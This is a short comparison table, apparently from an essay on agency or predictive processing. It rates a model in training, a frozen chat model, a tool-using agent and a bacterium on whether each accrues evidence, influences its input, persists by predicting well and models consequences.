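| System | Accrues model evidence | Influences its input | Persists by predicting well | Models consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
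| Model in training on fixed text | Yes, if the system includes the optimizer | No | No | No |
| Frozen chat model | Only for hypotheses within a conversation | Yes, through its own words and the user's replies | No | Possibly, when it compares replies before answering |
| Tool-using agent | Within a task, and across tasks only if developers retrain it | Yes, by running commands | No, except through its developers' choices | Yes, when it plans |
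| Bacterium | Arguably, by adjusting to recent concentrations | Yes, by swimming | Yes, if we count its responses as predictions | Probably not |
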